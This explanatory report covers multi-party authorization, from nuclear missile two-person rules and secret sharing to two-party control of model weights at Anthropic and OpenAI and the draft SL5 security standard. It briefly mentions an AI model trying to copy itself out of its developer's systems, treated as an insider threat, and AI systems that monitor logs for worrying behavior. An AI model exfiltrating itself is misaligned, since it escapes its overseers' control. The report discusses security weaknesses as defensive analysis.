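# Multi-party authorization for frontier AI weights and high-stakes AI actions

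## How a rule requiring two or more people works, from missile crews to digital keys

Multi-party authorization is a rule that an action goes ahead only if two or more separate people or bodies approve it. Banks use it for large payments, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. Security researchers and policy analysts have proposed extending it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, so that no single employee, executive or official could take certain steps with such a model. A key holder is any person or body whose approval, password or digital signature counts towards the required number.

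The proposals differ in what the keys would guard. Many concern model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and they are then stored in ordinary computer files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the files and has enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer.

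A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and may not notice the theft because the original stays where it was. A company that catches a customer misusing its AI service can close the account, because the model runs on the company's own machines. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where the thief can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. No later step can undo the theft, so approval has to come before access.

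Other proposals would require key holders to approve large computations. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so key holders could approve the start of a run and its continuation at intervals, and a refusal halfway through would still prevent the rest of the run. Key holders could also approve individual actions by AI agents, which are systems that can do things such as run code, send messages or move money themselves. These actions are smaller and far more numerous than training runs, so a rule would require approval only for the consequential ones.

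The usual model for a rule requiring two or more people is the handling of American nuclear weapons. The rule has a long record there, and the government has published a good deal about how it works.

### The two-person rule in a missile launch

In nuclear forces, multi-party authorization takes the form of the two-person rule, under which no one may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step alone. The U.S. Air Force (2020) states in its instruction on nuclear surety that the rule is meant to give anyone acting alone as few chances as possible to do something incorrect or unauthorized, and to reveal such chances when they arise. Incorrect acts can include honest mistakes, so the second person is there to catch errors as well as deliberate violations.

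Both members of a two-person team must be certified under a personnel reliability program, which monitors them for mental, physical and personal problems. They must also have completed safety training, know what the task requires and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Anyone who sees an unauthorized act must act immediately to stop it. The Air Force marks the areas where the rule applies as "no-lone zones", with signs posted only inside the entrances. The rule is violated when a lone person in such a zone has had the opportunity to tamper with something, even if the person touched nothing. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague had no such opportunity.

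The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply even in war. They permit deviations in an emergency, but never the use of a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The clearest example is the launch of a Minuteman, the land-based missile that the United States has kept in silos since the 1960s. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*, two officers in an underground launch control center start their shift by each putting a personal padlock on the red metal box that secures the launch keys, so neither can open it without the other. Only the president can order a launch, and a military command center converts the order into a coded message. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* explains that this message is reportedly only about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the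 time of launch, codes that prove the order's origin and codes that unlock the missiles.

The officers then check whether the order is genuine. They open a locked safe, take out a sealed authenticator, and compare its codes with those in the message. The authenticator is a card of secret codes prepared beforehand, which missile crews called a "cookie". The comparison tests only where the order came from, and the officers do not decide whether the order is wise. Both must authenticate it before they send any command to the missiles. One officer may sleep during a quiet shift, but the U.S. Air Force requires both to stay awake whenever the authenticator container is unlocked with its contents inside. Both must also be awake whenever a visitor is in the room, with a narrow exception for certain senior commanders.

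Once the crew members agree that the order is authentic, they take the keys from the box, strap themselves into their seats and turn the keys at the same moment on the commander's count. The two switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, cites this layout as an example of physical infrastructure enforcing what the regulations already require. The whole sequence took under five minutes for the Minuteman II, an earlier version, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

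The two key turns together produce a single vote, which is not normally enough to launch. A squadron has 50 missiles and five crews, and Knight-Boyle reports that the votes of any two crews launch the missiles. This is a k-of-n threshold, meaning that any k of the n key holders are enough, in this case 2 of 5. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes a senior Air Force code controller who explains that a crew that has "gone rogue" cannot launch by itself, and that other crews can override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

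The safety rules also provide for a "one-vote timer", which must run for at least 30 minutes so that other launch centers have time to notice a single launch command and block it. The timer would have little point if a lone vote could never take effect, so the assurance that one crew cannot launch alone seems to depend on somebody else watching. The U.S. Air Force normally requires at least two centers to be able to monitor and block every missile in the squadron. If one center could send a launch command that no other center could block, personnel must make the missile safe by hand, with a locked switch or with pins. A center operating by itself normally keeps only the code for blocking launches in its control panel. The arrangement combines a vote with a delay and a veto, but a veto is weaker than a required second vote because the action proceeds if nobody objects in time.

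The launch procedure relies on rules for split knowledge, which means dividing a secret so that no one person knows all of it. No individual, courier team or installation team may hold, at the same time, a combination of codes and devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Anyone who has had access to the current code values needs an escort to enter a launch center or silo that holds operational codes, which separates knowledge of the codes from unsupervised access to the equipment. The U.S. Air Force's surety instruction applies the same idea to doors. During some maintenance work at a launch center, two combination locks secure the entrance, and no team member may know both combinations at any point.

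The famous pair of keys may add little to all this. The computer scientist Matt Blaze toured a preserved launch site of the Titan II, a missile the United States retired in the 1980s. The key switches were ten feet apart, and a safe with a combination lock and two officers' padlocks held the keys and codes. The padlocks were ordinary commercial ones, and the safe belonged to a class that resists forced entry for five minutes. In *Notes from the No Lone Zone*, Blaze judged that the two-key turn may be "largely symbolic". Ordinary screws appeared to hold the console's maintenance panels in place, so a person alone in the room could have removed them and bypassed the switches with a short length of wire. The other officer's presence stood in the way. On this reading, the keys and padlocks make misconduct slow and visible to a trusted colleague but would do little to stop someone alone in the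 room.

### A lock in the weapon

The two-person rule gives no protection if both people agree to break it, or if someone else seizes the weapon from them. A permissive action link addresses those cases with a coded lock built into the weapon, which blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The original motive was to secure American weapons stationed with allies in Europe around 1960. Inspectors there found armed bombs on aircraft with allied pilots in the cockpit and a single young American sentry on the tarmac.

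The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) groups coded locks and human procedures under "use control", its term for all measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. One such lock, the permissive action link, requires a code before the circuits that prepare the warhead for detonation will work. The department claims only that the link delays a deliberate unauthorized detonation. A warhead may also let its custodians disable critical parts on command, or have sensors that detect tampering and disable those parts automatically. Intercontinental missiles have a separate system that requires a code before launch, in addition to any lock on the warhead.

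The value of a lock of this sort depends on who has the code, because one person with the code can open it. In a Minuteman launch, higher command sends the unlocking codes with the order, so the officers who control the missile do not have everything they need before then. Titan II crews already had their code. In the early 1970s the Air Force added a tamper-resistant valve to the missile's fuel lines, which opened only after the crew dialed in a six-letter code. But the crew kept that code in the same safe as the launch keys, and as Blaze observes, everything needed for a launch was inside the complex. The valve was an obstacle to an intruder or to one officer acting alone, but it added almost no protection against two officers acting together, because no third party held the code.

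Locks can also be combined with rules about people. Some early permissive action links were mechanical combination locks designed for split knowledge, in which two people each knew half of the digits. Ordinary model weights have no equivalent of these controls, so anyone who can load the file can use it.

### Three digital versions

Computers can enforce multi-party authorization in several ways, and the simplest is an approval workflow. An employee submits a request, such as to copy a file or run a command on a sensitive server. Software holds the request and notifies the people who can approve it. When someone other than the requester approves, the software carries out the request or opens access for a limited time, and it records both names. Computer-security specialists call the form with exactly two approvers dual authorization, and some AI developers call it two-party control. The protection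 depends on the software and the privileges around it. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers, create a second account or reach the server by another route can act without anyone else's approval.

A stronger method divides a secret, such as the key that decrypts a file, into shares. Simply cutting the secret in half is insecure because each half makes the rest easier to guess. If two people each know six digits of a twelve-digit code, either of them can find the rest by trying a million combinations, while an outsider would have to try a trillion. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. To make any two shares sufficient, his method treats the secret as a number S, draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height S, and gives each key holder one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore S. A single point is compatible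 with every possible value of S, so one holder alone learns nothing. (In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, which makes all those values equally likely.) Using a parabola instead of a line raises the requirement to three shares, and in general a curve of degree k − 1 gives a threshold of k. The secret is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the machine they use then has the whole secret and can keep it.

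A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A machine can be set up to require valid signatures from, say, three of five named holders before it follows an instruction. In the simplest version, each holder signs separately and the machine counts the valid signatures. In a threshold signature, each holder has a share of one private key, and the holders' devices jointly compute a single signature without ever assembling the key in one place. Either way, the holders authorize one particular message, and nothing they disclose can be reused to authorize another. The mathematics guarantees that the required keys signed a certain string of data, but not that the people holding the keys understood what the string would do.

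### The arithmetic of thresholds

Some simple probability shows what additional key holders buy. Suppose that each of n holders is corrupt or deceived with probability p, independently of the others, and that any k approvals suffice. Take one particular group of i holders. The probability that everyone in the group goes wrong and the remaining n − i holders do not is p^i (1 − p)^(n − i). The number of different groups of that size is C(n,i), which equals n! / (i! (n − i)!). A wrongful approval happens whenever k or more holders go wrong, so its probability is the sum over all those cases:

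P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(n,i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from k to n

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.02. For a 2-of-2 rule, the sum has one term, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. For 2-of-3, it is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.0012. Adding a third holder makes wrongful approval about three times as likely, because an attacker can choose among three pairs.

Designers accept that loss to gain availability. Blaze describes the control of nuclear missiles as an extreme case of a familiar trade-off in computer security between strong access control and high availability, and compares it with encrypting files that the owner must still be able to read after losing a key. The same formula gives availability when p is replaced by the probability that a holder can be reached. The table uses 0.9 for that probability and assumes that every holder who answers a legitimate request approves it.

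| Rule | Probability of wrongful approval | Probability that enough holders can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0004 | 0.81 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0012 | 0.972 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 0.991 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0038 | 0.9995 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.00000016 | 0.656 |

Under a 2-of-2 rule, nearly one legitimate request in five gets stuck, compared with about one in 36 under 2-of-3. A 3-of-5 rule has about a fifth of the risk of wrongful approval of 2-of-2 and far fewer delays, but an organization must find, vet and protect five people instead of two. Requiring everyone's approval makes sense mainly where everyone is readily available. Knight-Boyle notes that a launch from a submarine reportedly needs four crew members, who are all aboard the same vessel, so the 0.656 in the last row would be much too low for them.

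Holders can also make a system unavailable by deliberately refusing to approve an action. If k of n holders must approve, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block the action: one under 2-of-2, two under 2-of-3 and three under 3-of-5. If three of the five crews in a Minuteman squadron, six officers in all, refused a launch order, the other two crews would still carry it out.

The squadron has a threshold inside a threshold, because each vote takes two officers. Its figures therefore differ a good deal from the 2-of-5 row in the table, which treats each key holder as one person. If an officer goes wrong with probability 0.02, a crew casts a wrongful vote with probability 0.0004, and the 2-of-5 formula then gives about 0.0000016. Both officers of a crew are ready with probability 0.81, so at least two crews out of five are ready with probability 0.994. On these assumptions, ten people arranged in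 pairs do better than a 3-of-5 rule on both measures. The calculation leaves out the one-vote timer, which opens another path to a launch, and the power of other crews to block.

When requests come often, it matters whether p is the chance that a key holder is corrupt or the chance that one is fooled. A corrupt holder stays corrupt from one request to the next, so for corruption the formula applies to the group of holders as a whole, not to each request separately. An attacker who relies on deception can try again with each request. If each attempt against a 2-of-3 rule has an independent 0.02 chance of fooling each holder, an attacker allowed a thousand attempts has about a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

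All these figures assume independence, meaning that one key holder going wrong does not make another more likely to do so. Real key holders may share an employer, a manager, a computer system or a mistaken belief, so one fault or deception can defeat several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can make the true risk many times larger. Suppose that in a 2-of-2 rule the second person goes along half the time when the first has gone wrong. The probability of wrongful approval is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is 25 times the figure for an independent pair and only half the risk of trusting one person. Many organizations with two-person controls try to keep the pair independent by rotating staff and assigning jobs at the last minute, so that nobody can predict who the second person will be. The Titan program apparently did not, and its crews trained together and worked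 the same shifts for months or years. Blaze thought it plausible that groupthink could leave such close colleagues open to the same temptations and errors, although the Air Force presumably wanted teams that worked well together.

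## Two-party control over model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both use approval workflows to control access to their model weights. Anthropic has published more detail about its workflows.

The idea goes back at least to Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI. It compared the practice to two-key bank vaults and to the multi-party reviews already used in manufacturing, food production and financial technology. Anthropic wanted the same pattern for every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy frontier models. In its design, nobody has standing access to a critical system. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic was still introducing these controls in 2023, and suggested that governments require them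 of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from.

By May 2025, two-party control was part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which belongs to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic designed the standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It activated the standard with the release of Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed these protections. The standard covers theft as well as misuse, since anyone with the weights could run Claude without the filters that block such help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party control as one of more than 100 new security controls.

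### The four steps of a request

An employee who needs access to weights first authenticates with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The key is a small device that holds a private key and signs a challenge from the login system. It works only with the genuine site's address, so a fake login page cannot collect a signature that an attacker could reuse.

The employee then gives a justification. The approver can check whether the employee works on the stated project and whether that work needs the weights themselves. Investigators can later compare the justification with what the employee did.

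A second party must authorize the access at the time of the request, because whoever controls the account later could use a standing approval. A colleague who sees each request as it arrives may notice an odd one and can call the requester to ask about it.

Finally, the access expires automatically. Without an expiry date, permissions accumulate as people change projects, and every forgotten permission makes an account more useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the system also reduces what its security staff have to monitor. If few accounts can reach the weights at any moment, an attempt by any other account is easier to notice.

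Each request needs both the requester and an approver, which makes this a 2-of-2 rule, but it may be weaker if the requester can choose among many colleagues. If each possible approver has an independent 2 percent chance of being corrupt, or careless enough to approve anything, the chance that at least one of ten would approve a bad request is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. With fifty possible approvers, it is about 64 percent. A dishonest requester would still have to find the weak approver without alarming the others. Anthropic does not disclose how many people may approve a request or who selects the approver.

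The approver also does less than the second officer in a missile launch center, who stays in the room. Anthropic describes the approver as granting access, but doesn't mention a duty to monitor how the requester uses it. An employee could complete every step of the procedure to get access for a legitimate job, then copy something else.

### What a stolen account can reach

Suppose an attacker lures an engineer to a fake login page and steals a password. The password is useless without the security key, so the attacker tries to install malware on the engineer's laptop. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its devices, which it says blocks less sophisticated malware. A more skilled attacker might still get malware past this control and take over a session the engineer has already opened.

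Without two-party control, the attacker could copy any weights that the engineer was able to read. Under Anthropic's system, the attacker must first request access. This requires the engineer's physical key, so the attacker has to steal it or trick the engineer into using it. The attacker also needs a believable reason and a colleague's approval. If the colleague checks with the engineer in person, the engineer will find out about the false request. An attacker who also controls the colleague's account could approve the request, but would probably have to get past a second physical key.

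A patient attacker can also wait on the laptop until the engineer makes a genuine request. The colleague approves it for good reasons, and the attacker uses the access until it expires. Anthropic accordingly claims only that the system makes the compromise of any one account "less likely to result in exposure to model weights".

The attacker must then move the files out of the company. To hinder this, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, so larger models take longer to steal. At an illustrative limit of ten megabytes a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 56 hours to copy. An attacker with one hour would get 36 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of it. Anthropic has not published its real limit. In 2025 it called these controls preliminary and said it expected the permitted rates to eventually become low enough that stealing a model before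 anyone noticed would be very difficult.

Expiry shortens the time an attacker has, and the data limit reduces how much the attacker can take in that time. One deception is also less likely to defeat both controls, because an attacker may deceive an approver but cannot increase the network's speed that way.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed several more obstacles. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Only explicitly approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Even with valid credentials, an operation on a sensitive resource fails if it comes from outside approved network locations. An attacker therefore has to work through the company's own devices and network, where security staff collect logs and automated systems look for unusual patterns.

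Some ways of reaching the weights do not involve an employee requesting access. Servers must load the weights to answer customers' questions, so an attacker who took over one of these servers would not need anyone's approval. An engineer who could change the access software might be able to remove the approval step. To guard against code tampering, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure. It also requires cryptographic signatures on changes and makes designated teams responsible for critical parts of the code. Claude does some of the second reviewer's work on routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

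### The insiders outside the standard

Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promises a high level of protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. The standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders" or state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. Anyone who can make a request under two-party control therefore seems to count as sophisticated and fall outside the standard. Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop a dishonest requester, or a requester and an approver who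 plan a theft together.

The procedure still hinders a dishonest employee who acts alone, because that person has to deceive or recruit a colleague. But Anthropic said in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. The nuclear two-person rule, by contrast, focuses on insiders, the certified crew members who have legitimate access to the weapons.

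The definition also, oddly, allows for insiders with persistent access, although Anthropic's 2023 design was supposed to leave nobody with persistent access to critical systems. Anthropic does not say whether such people exist, how many there are, or whether they have to make requests.

The exclusion also makes the promise about criminals less clear. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee can request access, the criminal starts with many of the same powers as an insider whom the standard excludes. The real employee has the practical advantages of holding the security key and being able to answer a colleague's questions convincingly.

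Anthropic also acknowledged gaps in how it applied its controls. In May 2025, its plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" and better measuring whether staff resolved exceptions on time. It did not say whether any exceptions or bypasses affected two-party control. One that did could matter a great deal, because an attacker needs only one route that does not require an approver. Outside auditors had already suggested important improvements to the initial design of the controls, and Anthropic said it used simulated attacks to look for weaknesses. It published neither the auditors' findings nor the number of exceptions.

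### Staff at the companies that host the weights

Anthropic runs Claude in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft, an outside critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security commitments.

The critic argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and probably could not provide it. The three cloud companies are among the largest in the world, and all three also develop their own AI models. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the critic said, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude. A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights from a machine's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on the hardware protections needed to prevent this, but the critic believed that most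 data centers did not yet have them. The critic thought a theft was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where the company deployed its models, including the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions for partners. He would not discuss particular partnerships. A second Anthropic employee answered that the scenario was outside the policy, because an update on May 14, 2025 had excluded sophisticated insiders. On this reading, insiders could include employees of a partner company. The critic objected that hardly anyone would understand "insider" that way, and that it might expand the excluded group from perhaps 50 or 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000.

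The second employee then narrowed the claim, saying he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He was not sure why the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights. He did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies were authorized to access the weights themselves. People with physical access to the machines but no authorization were still in scope, and he had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. He said he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls.

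The remaining disagreement was about hardware. Another reply described Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. The review is better evidence than either side's general impressions, but it covers only one provider's system and does not show how well every site running Claude would resist a physical attack.

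Whichever side is right, an approval rule that binds only Anthropic's employees cannot protect the weights from a cloud company's staff. Those staff would not need Anthropic's approval to extract the weights, so only the cloud company's own hardware and procedures can stop them. The rule's strength therefore depends on who controls the machines as well as on who can approve a request.

Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protections against insider threats and approval of access to model deployments. These controls help against a lone technician but would do less in the critic's scenario, where the technician and the approver both work for the executive who ordered the theft. A second approver from Anthropic would be more independent, but would help only if the partner's machines could not release the weights without that approval.

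### OpenAI's system in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), published a year before Anthropic's ASL-3 report, outlines the company's research supercomputers at the time. OpenAI expected their security features to change.

OpenAI managed access through AccessManager, an internal service that sent each request to the approvers named in a written policy. The policy could be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage that held model weights required multi-party approval, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. This process resembles Anthropic's, although OpenAI did not say how many approvals "multi-party" meant.

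OpenAI had also connected GPT-4, its leading model at the time, to the service. When an employee searched for a resource, the model would suggest a role, meaning a package of permissions, that included access to it. This was meant to steer people away from roles that granted far more access than they needed. The requester checked the suggestion, and so did approvers if the policy required them. GPT-4 could not approve requests, but it influenced which requests the human approvers considered. If it suggested a role that was too broad, the requester and the approvers might all accept it for the same reason, a common-cause failure. But employees choosing for themselves may well pick the broadest role available, so the suggestions could have reduced the overall risk.

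OpenAI also required multi-party approval to merge any change into the deployed version of the code that configured the infrastructure. Automated checks restored the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day. An engineer acting alone therefore could not get around the access rules by rewriting them in the code. OpenAI stated this requirement more broadly than Anthropic later did, as Anthropic asked for additional reviews only on "some changes".

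OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research environment except to approved destinations, whereas Anthropic emphasized limiting the rate at which data could leave. Restricting destinations stops a thief from sending files to an unknown server but not from misusing an approved one, while a rate limit slows the theft wherever the files are going. OpenAI also said that research sometimes made it "vital to allow exceptions", with other controls to compensate. It did not say whether an exception could ever remove the need for a second approver.

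### What both companies disclose in 2026

Anthropic still had two-party control in 2026. In its February risk report, the company says that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. It removed part of the description for public safety reasons. The cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's next risk report again included two-party approval, as one of ten controls. Anthropic withheld its caveats to six of the ten and did not reveal which six. Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope.

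Two-party control is Anthropic's current practice, but the company could replace it with something it judged at least as strong. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but warns that the specifics may change. It has also dropped the detailed lists of required controls that earlier versions contained, which it found too rigid.

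The same policy recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry once AI can do the work of large teams of top researchers. Under this standard, developers should be able to show that even insiders with the greatest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on everyone up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan relies heavily on surveillance, with logs of all critical development work and AI systems that search them for worrying behavior by people or other AI systems.

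OpenAI now gives less detail than it did in 2024. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, lists multi-party approval among the access controls for unreleased weights, along with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. The framework does not mention AccessManager, model-suggested roles or approval of code merges, but OpenAI describes its list as incomplete, so it may still use them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was raising security standards in the environments where it trains and tests models, and that it expected models to do most security work soon.

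Even a perfect approval rule for weights would not prevent all unauthorized use of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at outside data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. The contractors could use the model without the weights, which they never reached. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

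Neither company discloses how many requests for weight access it receives, how many it refuses or who may approve them. They also do not say how long access lasts, whether an approver must come from another team, or whether anyone can override the two-party rule in an emergency. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could use a list of approvers to choose targets. Publishing the number of requests and refusals would reveal much less, but a low refusal rate would be hard to interpret by itself. Employees might ask only when they have good reason, or approvers might agree to everything. To tell the difference, a company could send its approvers realistic but improper requests and publish the share they caught.

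The nearest published evidence comes from Anthropic's coding tool, which often asks employees to approve a command before running it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought employees had probably stopped being careful because almost every command they saw was harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue. Requests for weights are probably much rarer, which should help, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing how many there are.

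## The RAND security levels and the draft SL5 standard

Anthropic does not promise that its present controls would stop a dishonest employee with access to the weights, or a state program aimed at the company. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) examined what it would take to stop such attackers and introduced five security levels for AI systems. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They defined each level by the attackers it should stop and gave it a benchmark, which lists the measures they estimated to be the minimum for that level. RAND offers the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a standard to certify against.

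Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Steps that need more than one person |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Making a full copy of the weights; changing sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Also reaching the machines that hold the weights |
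| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Also working with the system at all; taking any information out of an isolated network |

Approval by several people first appears at SL3, the lowest level that is meant to stop insiders. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data center. They approve a fixed number of copies, and RAND would allow at most 20 people to be able to make them. At least two people must also approve any update to sensitive code, and RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement, for example with a command that forces a change through.

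At SL4, RAND expects attackers who may control several employees' computers at once. Such an attacker could propose a malicious change from one account and approve it from another overnight, so the records would show two people instead of one. RAND therefore calls for a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, which gives other employees time to see the change and block it. Guards and electronic systems must also prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the machines without further approval or validation.

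The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

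### The task force and its adversary

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn the highest security level into detailed requirements. Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organization. Security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data-center operators contributed. The acknowledgments name Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but the paper notes that contributors may not endorse all of it.

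The draft SL5 standard assumes that the adversary is a state running one of its highest-priority operations. Such an operation is comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They could also use state infrastructure and secret access that their agencies had built up over decades. The main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, when a stolen model could help a rival state build better ones. The standard also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider, although this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

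The document is a preliminary draft, still numbered 0.1 in the working web copy that the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated in June. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, custom hardware and vetting programs. It aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. According to the Task Force's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches it.

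### Dual authorization and the custodians

The draft is an overlay on a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each control, it reproduces NIST's text and adds guidance for AI developers. NIST's control on dual authorization, AC-3(2), requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for whichever privileged commands or other actions it chooses.

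Thiergart and colleagues let developers choose which actions require multi-party authorization, but emphasize operations that involve the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. They require at least one of the people authorizing an operation on weights to be a custodian, an employee specially vetted and entrusted with direct access to weights or to their keys. The second person may apparently have a lower clearance.

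The draft requires technology to enforce the rule, through either cryptographic split knowledge or an approval workflow. The two methods do not protect equally well against a state. An attacker who took over the workflow server could forge both approvals, but to defeat split knowledge they would have to obtain both key shares or compromise the machine that combines them.

Custodians hold the highest of five sensitivity levels, which run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the American government uses for security clearances. At SenL-3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and the developer interviews them and their references. Custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company, and the developer intensively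 monitors how they use restricted systems. It rescreens custodians every 13 months and SenL-1 employees every 18 months.

The draft also applies the two-person rule to rooms. The developer's most sensitive computers form a network with no outside connections. All of the network's hardware and terminals must be in "Red Zones", windowless, shielded areas built to standards for handling secret intelligence. Two authorized people must be present there at all times. Only custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must accompany even someone at SenL-4 for the whole visit, and the developer logs everything the visitor does.

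This seems hard to reconcile with a small group of custodians. The network is for ordinary research as well as for storing weights, and it can extend to terminals in a company's offices. Researchers using those terminals would need either custodian clearance or a custodian with them at all times. A developer with several hundred researchers would have to clear most of them or employ many escorts. Clearing most of them would give far more people the clearance meant to distinguish custodians. RAND's stricter experts wanted access limited to a few dozen people at most.

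### Moving a copy between two sites

Suppose a developer has trained a model at one data center and wants to run it at another. At each site, the weights must stay inside a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that contains only the systems that need direct access to them. No network may directly connect one enclave to another. A transfer too large for the enclave's limit on outbound data has to travel on encrypted physical media, so the developer must put the copy on drives and carry them. A second person comes in at most of the steps:

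1. **Approving the copy.** Two people authorize it, at least one of them a custodian. RAND's SL3 benchmark would also require a senior executive.
2. **Entering the first Red Zone.** Two authorized people must be inside for as long as the work lasts.
3. **Encrypting the drives.** The draft's emphasis on cryptographic keys suggests that two people should also authorize the use of the key that protects the copy.
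4. **Taking the drives out.** RAND's SL5 benchmark requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves an isolated network.
5. **Carrying them.** The draft asks only for "appropriate physical safeguards", which may or may not include a second courier.
6. **Entering the second Red Zone.** Two authorized people must again be present.
7. **Decrypting and loading the weights.** This is another operation on weights, so two people authorize it, including a custodian.

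The list may offer less protection than its length suggests, because the draft does not require a different pair at each step. The same two custodians could approve the copy, make it, carry it and load it. A developer could improve on this by having different people approve the copies and handle the drives. It would then need a machine that counted the copies, since the handlers might otherwise use a genuine approval to make one drive for the second site and another for themselves. RAND's requirement that approvers fix the number of copies in advance helps here only if the equipment enforces that number.

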